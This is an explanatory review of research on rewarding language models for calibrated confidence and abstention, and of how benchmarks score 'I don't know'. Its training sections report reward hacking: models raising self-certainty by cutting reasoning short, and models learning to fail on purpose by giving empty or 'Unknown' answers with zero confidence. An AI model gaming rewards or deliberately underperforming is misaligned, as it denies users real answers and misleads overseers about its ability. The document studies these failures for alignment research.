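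### How the gains collapse

On a dataset of about 17,000 problems, He and colleagues compared five such rewards. Early in training, rewarding the majority answer matched or beat training with the correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The team varied the main training settings, but nearly every version eventually deteriorated, and the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

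The type of failure depended on how the reward measured certainty. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, which favours short responses, so the model's answers became too brief. Rewards that averaged uncertainty over the tokens led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Runs that used self-certainty or majority voting deteriorated more slowly.

Programming tasks showed a similar pattern. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that when models were trained on certainty, their responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, while ordinary reinforcement learning kept responses at about 5,300. Self-certainty rose, but the models solved problems no better. In this setting, a model can raise its certainty without persuading anyone, by leaving out reasoning where it might have been less certain.

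Keeping each adjustment small doesn't prevent the collapse. Zhao and colleagues' method rescales the differences in reward within each group of responses, which stops very large rewards from dominating. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) proves, with a constructed example, that even with this kind of rescaling, rewarding self-certainty can make accuracy rise and then fall.

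Some training runs avoid collapse. He et al. found that training on 128 problems or fewer remained stable, while training on 512 or more did not. When they trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong, its results on other mathematics tests still improved. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also finds a threshold in the number of problems. Above it, the model converges on the same answer to every problem, so its reward for its own answers approaches the maximum while its accuracy falls to chance. Models that were confident enough at the start never collapsed, but they also never changed an answer, so training corrected none of their mistakes.

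### How much the grader's doubt revealed

The strict judge's doubt was informative. The Qwen3.5 judge accepted only 37% of the untrained Llama's answers on the dataset with the capitals. About 83% of those answers were right, so any grader that strict has to reject at least 55% of the right ones. The judge rejected 56% of them and accepted just 2% of the wrong ones, which is close to the fewest errors possible at that acceptance rate. But about three quarters of the answers it rejected were right, and these came disproportionately from particular kinds of question.

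The cut-off then discarded most of the information in the judge's doubt. If the reward had been the judge's probability, "Rome" would have earned 0.96, compared with 0.5 for abstaining. With an uncertainty penalty of λ = 1, it would have earned 0.92. Yue and Vance didn't train with either rule. Neither would have fixed the opposite problem, because the judge gave almost half of Llama's wrong answers a probability above 0.5.

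Disagreement between reward models reveals only the errors that they don't share. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every model overrates a response by one point, it gets the same scores as a response that really is one point better. The penalty therefore did nothing about the lists and long summaries, where a warning would have been most useful. Partly shared errors also make a group less useful than its size suggests. By their formula, five reward models whose errors have an average correlation of 0.6 are only as useful as about 1.5 independent ones.

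A model's uncertainty about its answers is informative when training begins, since the answers it prefers are often right. But training on that uncertainty also changes it, and the model can become surer without becoming more accurate. Yue and Vance avoided this by taking the vote only once, before training, so their models could not increase their reward by becoming surer. None of the 18 runs that used the 20-vote rule collapsed. The fixed vote may not be the only reason, because those runs also lasted just 120 steps, had a KL penalty and rewarded the model for saying "I don't know".

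## Training runs in which stated confidence is scored

A developer with an answer key can have the model state its confidence alongside each answer and score that confidence by whether the answer is correct, instead of rewarding certainty alone. In the experiments so far, this has made stated confidence much more realistic with little loss of accuracy, as long as correct answers also earn enough reward. When correct answers earned too little, some models learned to fail on purpose.

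### One answer at a confidence of 0.8

Several of these experiments use Damani and colleagues' reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty (the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence). A model that states a confidence of 0.8 therefore receives 0.96 if its answer is right and −0.64 if it is wrong.

- If the answer is right, the penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, so the reward is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96.
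- If the answer is wrong, the penalty is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the reward is 0 − 0.64 = −0.64.

A model that is right on 80% of such answers averages 0.8 × 0.96 − 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.64. If it is right on only half of them, it averages 0.16, but could raise that to 0.25 by stating a confidence of 0.5.

The training procedure uses the reward for each response, not these averages. Damani and colleagues sample 32 responses to each question and compare each reward with the group's average. Suppose the average is −0.3 on a hard question. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.8 scores −0.64 and becomes less likely, while a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.2 scores −0.04 and becomes more likely. A right answer with a confidence of 0.2 would score higher, at 0.36.

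### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets separately. The first had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but a third of the questions lacked one of the two necessary paragraphs and another third lacked both. The second dataset had 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. For comparison, they trained the same base model for correctness only and asked for its confidence afterwards.

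The table gives results on the type of question used in training and on other datasets, which covered trivia, science, common sense and, for the HotpotQA models, mathematics. The HotpotQA test questions included both paragraphs needed to answer them.

| Training and test questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | None (untrained) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
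| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | None (untrained) | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness minus Brier | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | None (untrained) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
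| | Correctness minus Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other datasets | None (untrained) | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | Correctness minus Brier | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On familiar questions, scoring confidence sharply reduced the calibration error and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, it roughly halved the error to 0.21 or 0.25, which is still large. Training for correctness alone made calibration on unfamiliar questions worse than it was before training.

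Separation also improved, whereas it had barely improved under Leng and colleagues' corrections for reward models. The model trained on HotpotQA with a reward only for correctness stated a confidence of 0.9 or more for almost every answer. Its confidence happened to look well calibrated on one common-sense test because about 90% of its answers there were right.

The model also had to write an analysis of what might be wrong before giving its confidence, which could explain part of the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested this by asking the HotpotQA model trained only on correctness for the same analysis, which lowered its error from 0.37 to just 0.34. The model trained on the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

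The size of the improvement varied between models. With OLMo-2-7B, the error on HotpotQA was 0.38 after training for correctness and 0.09 after training with the Brier penalty. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.36 and 0.23.

### Models that learned to fail

A model rewarded only for calibration can score well by giving wrong answers and stating no confidence in them. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained to answer HotpotQA questions and continued training it on the Brier penalty alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When they applied the same reward only to the analysis and the confidence, leaving the answer out of the update, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08.

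They also tried adding the logarithmic score to the reward for correctness, but this combination still favours failure on hard questions. In a guessing game with five options and very little evidence, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. With the Brier penalty, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. Damani and colleagues did not see this behaviour on HotpotQA, where the model was right on 59.5% of questions when trained with the logarithmic score and 62.1% when trained with the Brier penalty.

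Tan and colleagues found gaming on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on two collections of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and on two versions of HotpotQA. One version kept all the paragraphs, and the other left out two at random, so some questions lacked necessary evidence. The table shows the model's accuracy after training with each of six rewards.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA with gaps, easy | HotpotQA with gaps, medium | HotpotQA with gaps, hard | HotpotQA, complete |
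|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
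| Correctness plus 0.19 × logarithmic score | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 65.4% |

The drop in accuracy is an indirect measure of how often the model gave up. On DeepMath, it gave up on almost every question under both of the combined rewards that favour failure. On HotpotQA with gaps, it gave up more selectively. Doubling the Brier penalty reduced the number of right answers by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. The full logarithmic score reduced it by 68%, 85% and 90%. By the end of training, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with zero confidence instead of attempting an answer.

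The theory predicts this order, because under the doubled Brier penalty failing has a higher expected reward than trying only when the chance of success is below 50%, and that threshold is higher under the full logarithmic score. The theory doesn't predict which datasets are affected. The model solved only a third of the hard BigMath problems, yet the doubled Brier penalty barely changed its accuracy on them. Tan and colleagues leave open when a model will discover that failing can bring a higher reward.

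The choice of test questions may partly explain why the two teams' results differ. Damani and colleagues trained on questions with missing paragraphs, but their results for the logarithmic score come from HotpotQA questions with complete evidence and from other datasets. If their model had given up only when evidence was missing, those tests would not have shown it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues' model lost two thirds of its accuracy on the easy questions too. That model was less than half the size of the other team's, and Damani and colleagues suspect that gaming depends on both the data and the size of the model.

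### Tilting a model towards caution

Tan and colleagues also tested whether rewards that treat overstatement and understatement differently push a model toward overconfidence or underconfidence as intended. They compared eight rewards that give no incentive to fail. These range from a correctness-only reward, which ignores confidence, to the rule that weights all confidence thresholds equally, which is the strictest on overstatement. They measured the effect as accuracy minus average confidence, which is negative when a model is overconfident.

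The rewards generally worked as designed. Models became less overconfident as the penalty for overstatement grew relative to the penalty for understatement. On BigMath, the model rewarded only for correctness was the most overconfident. The models trained with the ordinary Brier penalty and with the strictest reward were both well calibrated there, so the strictest reward did not cause obvious underconfidence. The same trend appeared with Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, except when Qwen3-4B was trained on DeepMath, where many responses had formatting errors.

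The strictest reward lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 41.9% to 29.2% on hard DeepMath problems and from 53.1% to 33.1% on easy ones. In theory, this reward gives a model no incentive to fail, so a reward can have the right incentives and still train a model poorly.

### One model for every threshold

Users differ in how sure they need a model to be before it answers. Wu and colleagues, mainly at ByteDance, first tried to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. They varied the threshold at random and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. The model hardly responded to changes in the threshold. It abstained too often even when the threshold was zero and wrong answers carried no penalty.

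They then had the model state its confidence and applied the thresholds afterwards. Averaging the reward over all thresholds gives the correctness-minus-Brier reward again. After this training on competition mathematics problems, the model had a calibration error of 0.08 and an accuracy of 62.1% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training for correctness alone gave a calibration error of 0.30 and an accuracy of 60.8%.

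On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems, the small model recognised its own mistakes better than GPT-5 did. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5, which the researchers had only prompted to state its confidence. GPT-5 solved 68.0% of the problems and the small model solved 39.5%, so the ability to judge answers is partly independent of the ability to find them.

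The skill carried over only partly to other subjects. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the small model was right about 6% of the time. Training on mathematics lowered its calibration error on this test from 0.82 to 0.46, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but far from GPT-5's 0.10. Separation rose from 0.56 to 0.70, which means the model became better at ranking its answers. It still overstated its chance of being right.

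Wu and colleagues also tested the critic's predictions as a measure of confidence. The critic is a second network that their training method uses to predict how much reward a response will get. On BeyondAIME, its predictions had the lowest calibration error of any method, 0.06. On SimpleQA, their error was 0.67, so the model's stated confidence transferred better.

### Penalties in the prompt and in training

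*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested whether released models abstain more when a prompt warns them of a penalty for wrong answers. It gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, questions from three datasets. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The prompt stated these scores and asked the model to maximise its expected reward. A control prompt allowed abstention but mentioned no penalty.

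On school mathematics, the models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. On medical exam questions, they never abstained in about 70,000 answers, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 99%. A model that answers everything and is wrong 6% of the time loses about 5 points per question, while one that always abstains loses nothing.

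Graduate-level science questions were a partial exception. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek's chat model rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. On one school mathematics problem, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the question was ambiguous and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong answer, so failure to recognise uncertainty was not always the obstacle. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would respond.

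Mohamadi and colleagues then used the penalty in training and called the method Reinforced Hesitation. In one experiment, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty, using difficult problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
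| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors and reduced the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced errors by another 2.5 percentage points but right answers by 19. That trade is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. With 10 points deducted per error, the most cautious model averages 0.35 points per problem and the next most cautious averages 0.30.

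A large penalty can also stop learning altogether. Mohamadi and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles for a time, then recovered and abstained on about 10%. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. At that penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 95%. A model may need practice to get there, and it gets none if it always abstains.

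Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with penalties that varied between 0 and 10 and were stated in its prompt. Its abstention rate on MATH changed by only 8 percentage points across that range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' failed first attempt. A developer who serves users with different needs can avoid the problem by training the model to state a confidence and applying each user's threshold afterwards. But if the harm from errors is known in advance, direct training may be better. In Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison on MATH, whenever errors carried a penalty, the separately trained models scored higher than a model trained to state its confidence.

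### Several answers and longer answers

Some questions have more than one good answer. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty. In one medical example, the model suggested tuberculosis at 0.4, pneumonia at 0.3 and bronchitis at 0.3. If the first two were acceptable diagnoses, the penalties would be 0.36, 0.49 and 0.09. Their average is 0.31, so the reward would be 2 − 0.31 = 1.69.

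On medical diagnosis, three-answer training gave the first answer a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.02 for a model trained to give one answer with a scored confidence and 0.34 for a model trained to give one answer without confidence scoring. But the first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model with scored confidence. On short programming tasks, three-answer training raised the first answer's accuracy from 27% to 48% and lowered its calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37.

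It did worse on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. The first answer's calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer training. Fewer than 30% of the sets contained the right answer, so the three confidences should usually have added up to much less than 1. The model tended to make them add up to 1 anyway, and training did not correct this.

Longer answers are harder to score because the answer key usually covers only the final result. Wu and colleagues had their model attach a confidence to each step of a mathematical solution, then combined these numbers into one and scored it against the final answer. Multiplying the step confidences can hide overconfidence. If a wrong solution has ten steps, each with a confidence of 0.8, the product is 0.11, which is appropriately low even though the model was confident in every step. If the lowest step confidence is used instead,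 the model must mark at least one step as doubtful to get the same combined number.

Wu and colleagues tested the model's confidence in individual steps by using GPT-5 as a judge and giving it the right final answer. The untrained model's calibration error was 0.46. Training on the product lowered it to 0.31, and training on the lowest confidence lowered it to 0.26. The model learned something about where its solutions were weak, even though training checked only the final answer. The judge did not affect the reward, so the model had no opportunity to learn to persuade it.

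Tan and colleagues describe a method, LoVeC, that does include a judgement in the reward. The model adds a confidence to each sentence of a long answer and receives a logarithmic score based on whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct. Without a separate reward for true sentences, this score too could reward deliberate failure, and the judge's mistakes can distort it.

### Calibrated numbers and honest wording

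The comparisons between rewards are good evidence that scoring confidence improves calibration. Damani and colleagues' correctness-only model is a weak control on its own because it had no practice in stating a confidence. But Tan and colleagues had all their models state a confidence during training, and those rewarded only for correctness were still the most overconfident.

The evidence is also limited to models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and most of the training questions had short answers that a program could check. No such check exists for a coding agent's patch that might fail months later, or for a research report that only an expert could assess. These experiments also can't show whether the same rewards would work on much larger models, which might judge their own answers better but might also learn sooner that failing can earn reward.

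The rewards also score only the number. A model could write "the answer is clearly Paris", add a confidence of 0.4 and lose nothing for the wording. Even a perfectly calibrated model would then mislead a user who reads the sentence and ignores the number. The numbers can also be inconsistent with one another. When Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to the same question from outside the training data, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

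In Damani and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the written analysis did not improve along with the stated confidence. It stayed generic and often mentioned no particular step of the solution. To make it more specific, they first trained the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy outside mathematics was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the extra stage. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

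The analyses on HotpotQA were more informative. Damani and colleagues removed the confidence numbers and trained other models to predict from the remaining text whether each answer was right. Small models predicted better from responses that included an analysis than from the correctness-only model's responses, which had none. A model with 7 billion parameters did about equally well with both kinds of response, so it could apparently detect doubtful answers from the solution alone.

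## Benchmarks and released models: how current scoring treats doubt

Most of the popular benchmarks for released models give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. In early 2026, leading models still answered too many questions even when researchers told them that errors would lose them several marks. By late 2026, some models declined to answer much more often, and a benchmark that penalizes errors ranked one of them above a rival that answered more questions correctly.

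### What benchmarks give for "I don't know"

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed four leaderboards: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The first two combine existing tests, so the four together contained ten different tests. Nine of these gave essentially no credit for abstaining. SWE-bench, for example, scores a broken patch the same as a note saying the agent is unsure how to fix the bug.

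The partial exception was WildBench, in which AI judges rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. A reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

Kalai and colleagues chose these tests for their prominence, so the tests are not a random sample. HELM as a whole includes hundreds of tests, and some reward abstention. In one, a Christian and a Muslim are seen running from a bombing, and the model must say who planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. But such tests seldom count towards the headline score.

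*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that under the usual scoring rule, a blind guess on a four-option question earns 0.25 on average and an abstention earns 0.

### What developers' own rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that, under the Model Spec, indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague because it does not specify how much worse a wrong answer is. Penalties of 0.1 and 9 would both fit it, although the best behaviour under each is very different.

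Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" that adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. By contrast, Moonshot's rubric for Kimi K2 prohibited hedges in open-ended answers.

A developer's guidelines can also conflict with the results it advertises. Kalai and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini 3 announcement, which used plain accuracy as the headline result on SimpleQA, although the test's creators did not intend it to be used this way.

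### Two models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions. They first asked the questions without instructions, then told the models to make a best guess because only right answers would earn credit.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
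| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini despite making almost four times as many errors. Deducting even a tenth of a mark per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. Telling both models to guess also puts it ahead, which suggests that GPT-5-mini was less accurate because it guessed less often, not because it had less knowledge.

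The table also indicates how well GPT-5-mini chose when to abstain. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per 100 but got only about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, roughly 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without being told to guess.

### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it states how errors and abstentions are scored, and "closed rubric" if it doesn't. Exams for people often state their scoring rules, but developers have usually applied error penalties after the test, when the model can no longer adjust its answers to them.

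They tested the difference on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple method of reducing errors, in which the model answers each question twice and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it says "I don't know".

In the table, each cell gives the average score without this check, then with it. A right answer scores 1 and an abstention 0.

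| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

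The first column shows why a developer might reject the check. GPT-5 got 49% of the questions right and 44% wrong without it, and 42% right and 14% wrong with it. The check reduced wrong answers by 30 per 100 questions and right answers by 7, but plain accuracy reflects only the drop in right answers.

Under open rubrics, the check improved every score. With a penalty of 1, scores rose because the errors it removed now count. This improvement doesn't depend on stating the rule, since the check also helps in the second column, where the rule isn't stated. With no penalty, the stated rule tells the model always to answer, so the researchers replaced abstention with a step that picks the better of the two answers. That step produced the gain of one or two points in the third column.

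Stating the rule also changed the models' own decisions. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions when the rule was unstated, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess.

### Why silence won at higher penalties

The researchers also set penalties of 3 and 9, which make answering worthwhile only above a 75% and 90% chance of being right, respectively. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four averaged below zero at both penalties, worse than the zero they would have scored by answering nothing.

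Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 40 right. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, it earns 40 points and loses 90, for a score of −50, even though 80% of its answers are right. At this penalty, the score is negative whenever fewer than 90% of the model's answers are right. At a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A model with a negative score would have done better to decline every question. It could do better still by giving only its surest answers, if it could pick them out.

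Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and the study compares an OpenAI model with three competitors' models. It used default settings, without tuning the models or equalising their running costs. The paper acknowledges that this is not a controlled comparison, so the results don't establish which company's model best identifies the questions it can't answer reliably. Comparing each model's scores with and without the check gives stronger evidence, because both scores come from the same questions and pairs of answers, and the code is public. But this comparison covers only one set of short factual questions and one method of reducing errors. The researchers trained no models, so they could not test whether open rubrics would lead developers to produce models that guess less.

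### Whether models act on their stated confidence

A model might answer too often because it overestimates its chance of being right, or because it does not act on that estimate. To separate these explanations, Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked ten models to state their confidence along with each decision to answer or abstain (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026). The questions came from a set of graduate-level science questions, a set of school mathematics problems and Humanity's Last Exam. The prompt stated the penalty for an error, which went as high as 100, but left the model to work out how confident it needed to be to answer.

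They measured each decision by its regret, the expected score a model gives up according to its own stated confidence. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 10 points, answering has a positive expected score only above a confidence of 10/11, or 0.91. A model that answers at a confidence of 0.67 should expect 0.67 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.63 points, when abstaining would have scored 0. Dividing this loss by 11, the penalty plus one, gives a normalised regret of 0.24, which equals the gap between the model's confidence and the 0.91 threshold.

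The researchers then applied the best rule themselves by discarding every answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. The table gives scores for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam. The scores are divided by one plus the penalty, then averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Normalised regret | Score from own decisions | Score with rule imposed |
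|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 0.76 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 0.94 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

All ten models gained from the imposed rule, by between 0.31 and 0.69. Their stated confidence was useful, but without the rule they answered even when it was low. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

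The regret measure assumes that a model's stated confidence is accurate, so low regret here does not show good judgement. Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret of the ten models but one of the worse scores. Its stated confidence in its wrong answers was so high that answering counted as reasonable. GPT-5-nano had the highest regret because it expressed the most doubt, and it gained the most from the imposed rule for the same reason.

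Even with the rule imposed, none of the ten models scored above zero on Humanity's Last Exam, so answering no questions would still have been better. On the science questions, three scored slightly above zero. On school mathematics, the rule lowered GPT-5-nano's score a little, because the model was nearly always right but stated an average confidence of only 0.81. An outside rule can make a model act on its stated confidence without making that confidence more accurate.

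Wang and colleagues' models hardly changed their behaviour as the penalty rose, whereas the four in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more. Many of Wang and colleagues' models were smaller and cheaper versions, and their questions mostly required reasoning instead of recall. The prompts also differed. Kalai and colleagues told models how much credit an abstention would earn, such as 75%, which is also the confidence a model needed to justify answering. But they found similar performance in a small test that stated penalties instead, so the wording may not explain much. Wang and colleagues also note that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever internal estimate guides its decision.

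### Current benchmarks that count errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The company's October 2026 update, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, removed questions that had become too easy. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining does not change it. A separate "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully right, including abstentions.

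In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, 68%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of about 70%. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, and its net score implies that it got about 59% of the questions right, got 5% wrong, and didn't fully answer the rest.

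Whether Carbon or Fable ranks higher therefore depends on the penalty. If the penalty for an error were less than about half a mark, Fable would be ahead. With a penalty of 9 and the same answers, Carbon would average about 0.2 and Fable about −1.3, so Carbon would do better than a model that never answered. None of the four models in the earlier case study managed that at the same penalty without the consistency check, although the questions there were different.

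The hallucination rate is easy to misread on its own, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Earlier in 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, can lower a model's score for answering more questions correctly. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions right and 15% wrong, and declines 5%. Its hallucination rate is 15/20, or 75%, so it earns 8 + 1.25 = 9.25 index points. If it instead answers the declined questions correctly, it gets 85% right and 15% wrong. Its hallucination rate rises to 100%, and its points fall to 8.5. The net score doesn't have this fault, because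 replacing an abstention with a right answer always raises it.

The main score on Humanity's Last Exam is accuracy, with no credit for abstaining, but the benchmark also reports calibration error, the gap between models' stated confidence and their accuracy. In mid-2025, most models had calibration errors above 70%. Wang and colleagues report errors from 47% to 85% across ten models. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, since a model that is always right but states 0% confidence gets the worst possible calibration score. The Intelligence Index uses a revised version of the exam, HLE-Diamond, and counts only right answers.

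### Whether benchmark scoring makes models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and training methods, so scoring that rewards guessing produces models that guess. Their survey shows that this incentive exists but doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to it.

One objection is that models would give false answers however benchmarks were scored. Kalai and colleagues partly agree. A model first learns by predicting text, and no pattern would let it infer an obscure person's birthday. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the data contain no errors. They use benchmarks to explain why later training doesn't remove such errors. In its announcement, OpenAI says that evaluations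 do not directly cause hallucinations.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also blames benchmark scoring, but adds that the reward models used in later training inherit human raters' preference for confident, fluent answers. The experiments on reward models described earlier support this, and the bias would remain even if every benchmark's scoring rules changed.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes that a benchmark's scoring rule affects the training reward only if developers also train on that benchmark. The paper still proposes changing benchmarks, and cites work in which training on school mathematics problems, with no reward for declining to answer, led to hallucinated tool use on other tasks. By this reasoning, a new scoring rule would take effect quickly where developers train on the benchmark and slowly where the benchmark only influences purchases and publicity.

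Another objection is that separate tests of hallucination already exist, so the main benchmarks don't need to change. Kalai and colleagues reply that a few such tests carry little weight against the many that reward guessing. Google, however, evidently reduced guessing in its recent models while most benchmarks still rewarded it. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the first version of AA-Omniscience with a score of 13, an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11% and Gemini 4 Argon's is 4%. The questions have changed, but probably not enough to explain such a large fall. It is unclear whether Google was responding to this benchmark, to customers or to its own priorities.

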